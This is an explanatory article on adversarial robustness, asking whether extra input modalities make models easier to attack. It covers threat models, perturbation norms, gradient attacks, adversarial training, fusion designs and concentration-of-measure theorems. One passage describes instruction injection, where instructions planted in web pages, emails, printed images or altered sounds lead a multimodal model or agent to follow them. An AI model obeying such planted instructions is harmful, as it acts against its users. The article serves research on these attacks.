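# Does adding input modalities unavoidably widen the adversarial attack surface?

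## What are adversarial examples, and what would it mean for the attack surface to widen?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern shifted each colour value by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, too little for a person to notice. The output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed from "panda" to "gibbon", the labels printed under the picture in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

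Researchers have since fooled speech recognisers, text classifiers and video models in similar ways. Many current AI systems accept several of these kinds of input at once, and a common view is that each added kind makes a system easier to attack. Whether that has to be true depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and on what "easier" means.

### Threat models, budgets and robust error

A claim about vulnerability needs limits on the attacker, because an attacker who can replace the whole photograph can get any answer. A threat model states which inputs the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses the limits as a set of allowed changes to each input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes a "white-box"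 attacker, who has full access to the network and its parameters. Carlini and Wagner defend this assumption as realistic because an outsider who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the threat model allows, and a norm measures the size of that change. Suppose an attacker alters 100 pixels by 0.5 each in a grey image of 10,000 pixels, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed, so it gives 100. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, and gives √(100 × 0.25) = 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, here 0.5. If the attacker instead shifts every pixel by 0.01, the ℓ0 change rises to 10,000, while the ℓ2 change falls to 1 and the ℓ∞ change to 0.01.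 The first attack, which is like a small sticker, is therefore smaller under ℓ0, while the second, which is like faint noise, is smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

Robust error is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget causes a mistake, and robust accuracy is one minus that. Robust error can be far higher than ordinary error. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (eight brightness steps out of 255). In this test, an ordinary network correctly labels 94.78% of the clean pictures and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

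Robust error is also hard to measure, since a failed attack does not show that no attack exists. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks that fooled the defended networks every time. Smaller corrections still happen. One model on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under the standard set of attacks but 73.10% under a stronger set, and the lower figure drops it to second place. Published robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds unless they come with a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction.

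### How attackers find the change, and how training resists it

Most white-box attacks use the same machinery that trains the network. Training relies on a loss L, a number that measures how wrong an answer is, and on its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. An attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input x instead, and learns for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it makes the answer worse. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value once, by the full budget: x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α, and after each one pulls the image back inside the allowed set (the projection, written Π):

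xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. Extra steps make the attack stronger. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had already trained to resist adversarial examples was 56.1% accurate against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps, and 45.8% against twenty.

They had hardened it by adversarial training, which uses projected gradient descent to find damaging changes to each batch of pictures, then updates the network to give the right labels anyway. Formally, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of the worst loss within the budget, min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where δ is the attacker's change. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures, to 87.3% for this network, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared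 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found that clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the benchmark. Network size also matters, since small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against strong attacks ended up giving every picture the same label. The best entry on RobustBench as of April 2026, trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so it still mislabels about a quarter of the pictures under attack.

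### Modalities and how models combine them

*Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017) defines a modality as the way something happens or is experienced. For a machine, it is a kind of input, such as text, images, audio, depth, or LiDAR (distances measured by laser). *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) adds force and vibration readings from touch sensors. Fusion combines several modalities into one prediction, and three designs are common.

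The simplest way to combine modalities is to join the raw inputs. For example, an engineer can add a depth map to a colour photograph as a fourth channel. A 224 by 224 picture then grows from 150,528 numbers to 200,704, and one network processes them all from its first layer.

A second design gives each modality its own encoder, a network that turns the input into a shorter list of numbers called features, and then joins the lists. Engineers can also join the branches later, when each has almost reached its own decision. *Exploring Fusion Strategies for Multimodal Vision-Language Systems* (2025) describes this late joining as easier to build but more likely to miss connections between the modalities.

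Multimodal language models mostly take in image or audio features as extra tokens. A token is normally a fragment of text, which the model represents as a list of numbers. An image encoder produces features, and a small connector converts them into lists of the same length, which the language model processes alongside the text. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) calls this the dominant approach. In *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), for example, one second of sound becomes 25 such tokens. An attacker usually controls the sound and not the tokens, so the relevant input dimension is that of the recording.

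Papers name these designs inconsistently, so it is safer to classify a model by where its inputs are combined than by the name a paper uses. In *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), "early fusion" means merging raw or low-level inputs. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 125 models, uses the same term for merging features that have passed through an encoder but have not yet entered the language model. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses another term, "native fusion", for models without a separate visual encoder. The designs are also becoming less distinct. According to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), newer models such as Gemma 4 process audio inside the main network.

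### Three meanings of "wider"

Several recent papers claim that more modalities mean more exposure. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* that multimodal models inherit the vulnerabilities of all their modalities and that the threat "amplifies". Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK* that diverse inputs and the alignment of their features "significantly increase the attack surface". Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, and Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, both refer to an "expanded attack surface".

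These authors mostly assert the claim without deriving it. Jain and colleagues come closest to giving a mechanism. In their account, encoders inherit the weaknesses of the image or audio models they came from, and a corrupted feature then spreads into the fused result. That explains how an attack gets in, but not whether the combined system fails more often than a system with one input would have. Fox and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the image input of two open models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, and lowered their accuracy at answering questions about pictures. This shows that the image channel can be attacked, but a model without one could not have attempted the task.

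In computer security, "attack surface" has a settled but weak meaning. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. By this definition, a new camera or microphone widens the surface because it adds an entry point, and no experiment could show otherwise.

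People who worry about multimodal models usually mean something stronger. They may mean that robust error rises on the same task, so an attacker with a given budget can cause errors on a larger share of inputs. Or they may mean that a smaller change is enough to cause an error. The two are linked, because robust error at budget ε is the share of inputs whose smallest damaging change fits within ε, but at any one budget, one can get worse without the other.

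A toy detector shows how all three can differ. A camera gives a score of +1 if a person is present and −1 if not, and the detector classifies by the sign of the score. An engineer then adds a weaker heat sensor, which reads +0.5 or −0.5, and the detector now classifies by the sign of the sum. The attacker may shift each reading under attack by up to ε (an ℓ∞ budget).

| Detector and attacker | Shift needed per reading | Robust error at ε = 0.5 | Robust error at ε = 0.8 |
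|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only; attacker shifts camera | over 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Both sensors; attacker shifts camera | over 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Both sensors; attacker shifts both | over 0.75 | 0% | 100% |

The second sensor doubles the entry points. It makes the attack harder for someone who can reach only the camera and easier for someone who can reach both sensors, while robust error at the lower budget does not change. The choice of norm can reverse the result for the attacker who reaches both. With a single ℓ2 budget covering both sensors, that attacker needs a change of more than 1.5/√2, about 1.06, which is slightly more than the camera-only detector required.

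This accounting is harder in real systems because changes in brightness and changes in sound have no common unit. Jain and colleagues therefore give each modality its own budget, εᵢ. This is sensible, but it gives the attacker an additional budget with every new modality. A comparison between a one-channel and a two-channel model then partly reflects how much perturbation the threat model allows.

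### Small changes and planted instructions

Some attacks through an image or a recording have little to do with small changes. In instruction injection, an attacker places readable or audible instructions in content that a model takes in, so that the model follows them. Sun and colleagues describe attackers planting such instructions in web pages and emails that an AI agent later retrieves, and a sentence printed in a photograph can also carry them. Before Carlini and Wagner wrote their paper, attackers had made sounds that a phone recognises as a spoken command and people do not. In a footnote, Carlini and Wagner exclude these sounds from adversarial examples because they do not resemble the original input.

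The distinction matters because only the small-change attack depends on input dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this dependence using a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size m, changing every input by ε can move the total by εmn, so the total change grows with n even though each input changes only slightly. A printed instruction works because the model can read and can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it encounters, so extra pixels don't help once the instruction is legible. Kapoor and colleagues describe a mixed case, in which the attacker hides the instruction in an altered image or sound and pairs it with a harmless text prompt. Input dimension may matter there for hiding the instruction.

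### What "unavoidably" would have to mean

On the strong reading, adding a modality makes every possible model for the task more vulnerable, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weaker reading concerns only models as people actually train them, and experiments can provide direct evidence for or against it.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a deep network with enough units can represent practically any function, including one that resists small changes to its input, whereas a shallow linear model cannot stay constant around its training points and still give different outputs for different points. They added that ordinary training does not require this resistance, so it may not find a robust network even though one exists.

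Adversarial examples are unavoidable when the attacker's budget is large. Mądry and colleagues show that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into uniform grey and so defeat any classifier. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, so its attack must have been too weak. This argument holds for any number of inputs. The more serious argument for inevitability concerns small budgets and relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space.

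## Does a larger input space logically imply a more vulnerable system?

Two short arguments seem to give opposite answers. The first is that an extra input channel gives the attacker more options, which can only make the system more vulnerable. The second is that a model can ignore an input it does not need, so an extra channel need not make the system more vulnerable. Both arguments are correct, because they compare different things.

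### More options for the attacker

Consider a fixed model f(x₁, x₂), where x₁ might be a camera image and x₂ a sound recording. If an attacker who could change only x₁ can now change x₂ as well, every earlier attack still works, because the attacker can leave x₂ alone. Robust error therefore cannot fall, and it rises if changing x₂ lets the attacker cause errors on more inputs.

This nested-options argument relies only on the definition of robust error. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use the same ordering in their definitions. They describe an attacker by the set of inputs it can substitute for x, and call one attacker stronger than another if its set always contains the other's. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) applies the idea to several kinds of change to a single input,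 and takes the worst loss across all of them.

The argument holds whether each channel has its own budget or the channels share one, because the attacker may use all of a shared budget on x₁. It can fail if an experimenter forces a split, such as half the budget on each channel. A joint attack can also do less measured damage than a single-source attack within the same budget, but this means the joint search was too weak. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) found, as expected, that attacking colour and thermal images together did more damage than attacking either alone at every budget they tried.

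However, the nested-options argument is about two attackers on the same model. Someone deciding whether to add a microphone to a camera system is choosing between two models, and the argument doesn't show which one is more vulnerable.

### A model can ignore the new channel

Suppose the best camera-only model, g(x₁), has a robust error of 20%. An engineer can build a two-channel model that discards the sound, x₂, and returns g(x₁). No change to the sound, however large, can affect its output, so its robust error is also 20%. The best two-channel model is at least as good as this one, so adding x₂ cannot raise the lowest achievable robust error on the same task.

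Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) make this argument for ordinary accuracy in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* For any single-modality network, there is an equally good multimodal one whose final layers "mute" the other modalities. The argument extends to robust error because, as noted above, a muted channel cannot carry an attack. This requires that the attacker's power over x₁ stay the same and that the models under consideration include one that ignores x₂.

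A theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If an attacker can turn two examples with different correct labels into the same altered input, any model must get at least one of them wrong. Their theorem shows that, for two equally common classes, the lowest possible robust error is half the largest share of examples that can be paired in this way. Adding a channel can break such pairs but cannot create them, because the attacker must now make the sounds match as well as the pictures.

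Both arguments fit on one line. Write R(f; 1) for the robust error of f when the attacker can change only x₁, and R(f; 1, 2) when the attacker can change both channels. Then

min R(f; 1) ≤ min R(f; 1, 2) ≤ min R(g; 1)

where f ranges over models that take both inputs and g over models that take only x₁. The left inequality is the nested-options argument, and the right one is the ignore-the-channel argument.

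### An example with two sensors

Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the two sensors reads y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker may shift reading i by up to εᵢ. The figures that follow are calculated from the normal distribution, not measured in experiments.

A model with one sensor guesses y from the sign of the reading. It errs when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9% of the time. If the attacker shifts the reading by 0.5 in that direction, the noise only has to exceed 0.5, and the error rate rises to 30.9%.

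Averaging two sensors cuts the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.71 and the clean error to 7.9%. An attacker who shifts one reading by 0.5 moves the average by 0.25, which raises the error to 14.4%. Shifting both readings by 0.5 moves the average by 0.5 and raises the error to 24.0%. The extra channel helps even under this joint attack because, although the attacker has twice as many entry points, the average moves only as far as a single reading would, and the lower noise makes that shift less likely to cause an error.

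Now suppose the attacker shifts the second sensor by 3 and leaves the first alone. When y is +1, the average is centred on −0.5 instead of +1, and the model is wrong 76.0% of the time. This is worse than random guessing and much worse than using the first sensor alone.

The fault lies in the equal weights. Suppose the model predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of zero or more. For y = +1, the worst attack lowers the mean of this sum by w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂. (Damage to a trained network adds up over its channels in the same way, to a first approximation.) The standard deviation of the sum is √(w₁² + w₂²), so the robust error is

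Q( [w₁(1 − ε₁) + w₂(1 − ε₂)] / √(w₁² + w₂²) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The best weights make the fraction as large as possible. If both budgets are below 1, this happens when (w₁, w₂) points in the same direction as (1 − ε₁, 1 − ε₂). If ε₂ is above 1 and ε₁ below it, any weight on the second sensor lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so its best weight is zero. A negative weight does not help, because the attacker then shifts the reading the other way. In general,

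wᵢ ∝ max(0, 1 − εᵢ), with robust error Q( √(Σ max(0, 1 − εᵢ)²) ).

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves the version in which every sensor has the same budget, ε. The best linear weights are the class means, each moved towards zero by ε, or set to zero if it is smaller than ε. Giving each sensor its own budget only changes ε to εᵢ.

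A more complicated model would not do better. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for two Gaussian classes with opposite means, no classifier beats the best linear one, provided the attacker's set of allowed shifts is convex and symmetric. In their proof, the attacker shifts the readings so that both class means move towards zero, whatever the model. In the two-sensor example, the shifted classes are still Gaussian but have closer means, and the formula above gives the lowest possible error in classifying them. If εᵢ is 1 or more, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes on that sensor.

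| Shift allowed (sensor 1 / sensor 2) | Sensor 1 alone | Plain average | Best weights | Error with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 15.9% | 7.9% | 1 : 1 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 / 0 | 30.9% | 14.4% | 1 : 2 | 13.2% |
| 0 / 0.5 | 15.9% | 14.4% | 2 : 1 | 13.2% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 30.9% | 24.0% | 1 : 1 | 24.0% |
| 0 / 3 | 15.9% | 76.0% | 1 : 0 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 / 3 | 30.9% | 85.6% | 1 : 0 | 30.9% |

The error with the best weights never exceeds the error of sensor 1 alone, as the ignore-the-channel argument implies, but the error of the plain average exceeds it in the last two rows. With a budget of 0.5 per sensor, the inequalities above are 13.2% ≤ 24.0% ≤ 30.9%.

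### When the second sensor helps

The attacker's budget on the new channel, ε₂, matters most. If the attacker can reach only the second sensor, a plain average of the two sensors beats the first sensor alone until ε₂ reaches 2 − √2, about 0.59. With the best weights, the average beats it until ε₂ reaches 1. Between these two values, plain averaging makes the system worse even though the second sensor still carries usable information.

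Adding more sensors reduces the error further when ε is below 1 and increases it further when ε is above 1. Averaging n equally exposed sensors gives a robust error of Q((1 − ε)√n). With every sensor under attack at ε = 0.5, the error rate is 2.3% for sixteen sensors and 30.9% for one. At ε = 1.5, it is 97.7% for sixteen sensors and 69.1% for one.

The second sensor must also provide independent evidence. If the attacker shifts both readings by 0.5, the error is 24.0% with independent noise, 28.2% when the noise has a correlation of 0.5, and 30.9% when the second sensor copies the first. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the best weights for correlated noise as Σ⁻¹(μ − εz*) and proves that no non-linear rule does better. Here μ is the class mean, Σ is the noise covariance matrix, ε is the attacker's budget,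 and z* is the attacker's best shift, scaled to a budget of 1. A positive correlation ρ also lowers the budget at which an exposed sensor becomes useless. If the attacker can't reach the first sensor, the second deserves zero weight once the budget for shifting it, ε₂, reaches 1 − ρ. That threshold is 1 for independent noise and 0.5 for a correlation of 0.5.

The benefit of adding a sensor also depends on which sensor the attacker can alter. The error in the second and third rows of the table ends at 13.2%, but it falls from 30.9% when a protected sensor is added to an exposed one, and only from 15.9% when an exposed sensor is added to a protected one. Both results assume that the designer knows which sensor is exposed. If the attacker can shift either reading by 0.5, but not both, and the designer doesn't know which, the best linear weights are equal and the error is slightly higher, at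 14.4%. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports a similar trade-off in models trained to resist several kinds of perturbation at once.

When the attacker can replace any one reading with any value, ignoring a channel no longer works as a defence, because the designer does not know which reading to ignore. Two sensors are then no better than guessing, because the attacker can take one example with y = +1 and another with y = −1, change one reading in each, and produce identical pairs. With three sensors, a majority vote is still correct whenever all three original readings have the correct sign, so it is wrong about 40.5% of the time. No weighted sum can match this, because the attacker can reverse the total's sign by shifting any reading with a non-zero weight far enough. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021)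 studies attackers of this type, who can change only a limited number of values. It contrasts them with attackers who are limited in how far they can shift the values, against whom the best rule is often linear.

### Whether training finds the robust weights

Ordinary training uses clean data, on which the two sensors are equally informative, so it gives them equal weights. With those weights, the error is 76% if an attacker later shifts the second sensor by 3.

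Adversarial training can avoid this. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for two equally common Gaussian classes, minimising the worst-case value of any strictly decreasing loss gives the same linear weights as minimising robust error directly. But the attacks used in training must match the real attacker's budgets. Training against shifts of 0.5 on both sensors still gives equal weights, and the error is still 76% if the real attacker can shift the second sensor by 3.

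Robust weights also raise the error rate on clean data, from 7.9% with equal weights to 9.0% with the 2 : 1 weights in the table. Larger inputs also require more training data. For linear classifiers, Dobriban and colleagues bound the gap between robust error on the training examples and true robust error by a quantity that grows as √(p/n), where p is the number of input values and n is the number of training examples.

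Deep networks often fail to learn the muting solution, even when it would improve their clean accuracy. Wang, Tran and Feiszli trained networks on Kinetics, a dataset of videos showing 400 kinds of human action. A network that used only the video frames was 72.6% accurate. Adding audio lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both audio and optical flow (a map of the motion between frames) lowered it to 70.0%. The combined networks overfitted, partly because the modalities overfit at different rates. Reweighting the training loss of each modality raised accuracy to 75.8%. *Modality Competition* (2022) confirms that the best single-modality network can beat the joint one, and finds that joint training may learn good features for only some of the modalities. If training misses the muting solution even when it would improve clean accuracy, there is little reason to expect training to protect a network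 against attacks absent from the training data.

Multimodal language models also have trouble ignoring irrelevant input. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added random encyclopaedia text to yes-or-no questions about images. On one benchmark, the text alone changed 4.3% of the answers from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model. This rose to 42.0% when a sentence introduced such text as possibly related to the image. Two other models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3, changed fewer than 10% of their answers under the same conditions. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that this happens because attention layers divide a fixed total of weight among all tokens. Extra tokens always take some of that weight, so the evidence from the image counts for less.

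Irrelevant images cause a similar problem, but training can largely remove it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) attached unrelated screenshots to text questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 69.3% to 57.0%. They then fine-tuned the model on examples with distracting or adversarially altered content in the irrelevant channel, and penalised it when that content changed its output. Afterwards it scored 69.8% without the screenshots and 69.7% with them, although the fine-tuning had included no screenshots. Nobody chose the added texts or screenshots to cause the most errors, so both experiments measure distraction, and robust error could be higher.

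Trained models are also less robust to deliberate attack than the best achievable model. Bhagoji and colleagues compared adversarially trained image classifiers with the theoretical optimum for the same images and found that the gap widened as the attacker's budget grew. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, found that a sound classifier with added video was no more robust to an attack on both inputs than an audio-only classifier was to an attack on its audio. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) shows that ordinary fusion models are vulnerable to an attack on one source, but that training can make them more robust. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that attacks are stronger when they concentrate on the weaker modality, and proposes a training method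 that evens out the difference between modalities.

### Tasks that need the new channel

The ignore-the-channel argument applies only when the task stays the same. A text-only model cannot describe a photograph, and a model that ignores the photograph can only guess. This task has no single-channel baseline, so it makes no sense to ask whether adding vision made a model more vulnerable at it. Wang, Tran and Feiszli note the same lack of a baseline for locating the source of a sound in a video.

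One can still compare two systems over all the requests they receive, but the result depends on whether requests a system can't handle count as failures. Suppose 80% of requests need only text and 20% need a picture, and a multimodal system has a robust error of 10% on the text requests and 40% on the picture requests. Its overall robust error is 16%. A text-only system that is equally robust on text has a robust error of 10% if the picture requests are excluded, or 28% if each counts as a failure. The multimodal system therefore looks worse if the text-only system's picture requests are excluded, but better if they count as failures.

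When a request needs only text, a system that also accepts images can still be no more vulnerable than a text-only one if it ignores the image, provided it can tell that the request doesn't need it. This is harder than always ignoring images, because the same network must use them for some requests and disregard them for others.

For the picture requests, the system cannot ignore the image, but that alone does not make small-change attacks unavoidable. By the pairing argument of Bhagoji and colleagues, an attacker can force an error only where two pictures have different correct answers and changes within the budget can turn both into the same altered picture. With a norm budget of ε, the two pictures must be at most 2ε apart. How often this happens with real pictures depends on the data and cannot be deduced by logic alone.

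## Why does high-dimensional geometry seem to make adversarial examples inevitable?

Several theorems published in 2018 use concentration of measure to show how common adversarial examples must be under certain assumptions about the data. If the inputs of each class spread widely through a high-dimensional space, then almost every input is a small change away from a different label, whatever the classifier.

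### The half-sphere picture

If the southern half of an ordinary globe of radius 1 is red, a random point on the globe has a 55% chance of being in the red half or within 0.1 of it, measured along the surface. On a half-red sphere of the same radius in 100 dimensions, the chance is about 84%. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32 by 32 colour picture, only about two points in 100 million are more than 0.1 from the red half.

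This happens because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/n. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so its typical size is 1/√n, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, and a short step from almost anywhere in the northern half reaches the southern half.

Dividing the sphere less neatly does not help the classifier. By the isoperimetric inequality, if a set covers at least half of the sphere, its ε-expansion (the set plus every point within ε of it) is at least as big as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere. The half-sphere is therefore the best case for the defender. The same principle explains why a ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume.

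### The proof for any classifier

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this picture to prove a theorem about classification. Suppose a classifier gives every point on the sphere one of several labels, and consider a label, say "cat", that covers at most half of the sphere. This condition excludes at most one label, because two labels can't each cover more than half. The proof has four steps.

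1. The points with any other label cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of those points covers at least as much as that of a half-sphere, which is at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).
3. A cat picture is safe only if it lies outside this expansion, because only then do the picture and everything within ε of it have the label "cat". The safe region therefore covers at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
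4. Cat pictures may be unusually common in the safe region. Let V_c be the highest density that they reach anywhere, relative to an even spread over the sphere. The share of cat pictures in the safe region is then at most V_c times the region's size.

At least the following share of cat pictures is therefore either misclassified already or within ε of a point with another label:

1 − V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

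This is a lower bound on every classifier's robust error for the class. With ε = 0.1, it gives the following values.

| Dimension n | V_c = 1 | V_c = 2 | V_c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 24% | no guarantee |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| 3,072 | all but 1.3 in 10 million | all but 2.7 in 10 million | all but 13 in 10 million |

The V_c = 1 column describes a class that spreads evenly over the whole sphere, so a classifier that assigns the class's label to at most half of the sphere misclassifies at least half of the class before any attack. Two classes that each fill their own half have V_c = 2, and ten classes that divide the sphere equally have V_c = 10. These differences matter a great deal in 100 dimensions but hardly at all in 3,072, because V_c only multiplies a number that shrinks exponentially with n.

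### Pictures in a cube

Pictures do not lie on a sphere. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a picture is a point in a cube with n dimensions. No single shape plays the part of the half-sphere there, so Shafahi and colleagues borrow an inequality from the normal distribution. They map normally distributed points onto the cube, with a function that shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), and carry the inequality across. For a class that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the share of inputs that it misclassifies or that an attacker can push to another label within an ℓ2 budget of ε is at least

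1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U_c is the highest density of the class in the cube. An even spread has U_c = 1. The theorem as printed has −2πε² in the exponent, but the proof gives −πε², as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out. The misprint overstates the guarantee. With ε = 1 and U_c = 1, it would leave at most 0.03% of inputs safe, and the correct figure is 0.7%.

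The dimension n has disappeared from this formula, but it returns with the choice of budget. The diagonal of the cube has length √n, so a fixed ℓ2 change becomes less visible as pictures grow. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore rewrite the bound in terms of the mean squared change per value, γ = ε²/n:

1 − U_c·exp(−πnγ)/(2π√(nγ))

If U_c is 1 and the typical change is 0.01 per value, or two and a half brightness steps out of 255, at least 89% of inputs are vulnerable for 32 by 32 colour pictures. The figure is at least 99.7% at 64 by 64, and at 224 by 224 the bound leaves at most about one input in 10²² safe.

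Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for attackers who may replace a few values completely. If an attacker can replace k of n values, the vulnerable share is at least 1 − 2U_c·exp(−k²/n). When U_c = 1, this lower bound is 92% for replacing 100 of 3,072 values and 99.7% for replacing 1,000 of 150,528, a much smaller fraction.

### Why the ℓ∞ guarantee is weak

Most published robustness figures use the ℓ∞ norm. The cube bound is the same for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2, but ε must stay well below 1 for ℓ∞, and the simple formula gives no guarantee for the usual budget of 8/255. With a tighter version of the bound, a set filling half of the cube expands to at least 53.1% of it at that budget, for any n.

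The bound can hardly be improved, because some classifiers come very close to it. One example is a classifier that tests only whether the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel, but only that one affects the result, so the half-cube grows from 50% to 50% plus 8/255, or 53.1%. Another classifier might test whether the total brightness exceeds n/2. In a picture of 3,072 independent random values, the total has a standard deviation of 16, and the attacker can move it by 96. Both classifiers divide the cube in half, but the attack fails on almost every input to the first and succeeds on almost every input to the second. The geometry of the cube therefore does not force classifiers to be vulnerable under ℓ∞, and their vulnerability depends heavily on how they combine their inputs.

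More classes strengthen the ℓ∞ bound a little. In any input dimension, at least 6% of inputs are vulnerable at 8/255 if two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, and at least 23% are vulnerable if 1,000 equal classes divide the cube.

### Other theorems, other assumptions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, study one artificial task, in which a classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. They prove that if a classifier makes some mistakes on the inner sphere and its accuracy there is p, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, the average distance is at most about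 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

Their experiment shows that a network can make mistakes close to typical points even when a large test finds none. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors on 20 million new points. An attack that moved only along the sphere still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no mistakes.

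Adversarial examples are nevertheless avoidable on this task, since a classifier that measures the distance from the centre is always right. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that can represent this rule. It learned a perfect boundary with unlimited data, but with a million training points the boundary was wrong along 325 of the 500 axes, although the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust solution, which uses the distances between points. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart, so points on the inner sphere are closer to one another than points on the outer one.

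*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) replaces the sphere with any space in which measure concentrates. Let α(b) be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set filling at least half of it. If a classifier's mistakes cover more than α(b₁) of the space, then more than half of the space lies within b₁ of a mistake. Otherwise, the points farther than b₁ from every mistake would fill at least half of the space, and at most α(b₁) of the space could lie farther than b₁ from them. The mistakes cover more than that, so at least one would have to be within b₁ of these points, which is a contradiction. An attacker who can move inputs by up to b₁ can therefore reach a mistake from more than half of them, and one who can move them by up to b₁ + b₂ can reach a mistake from all but a share of at most α(b₂).

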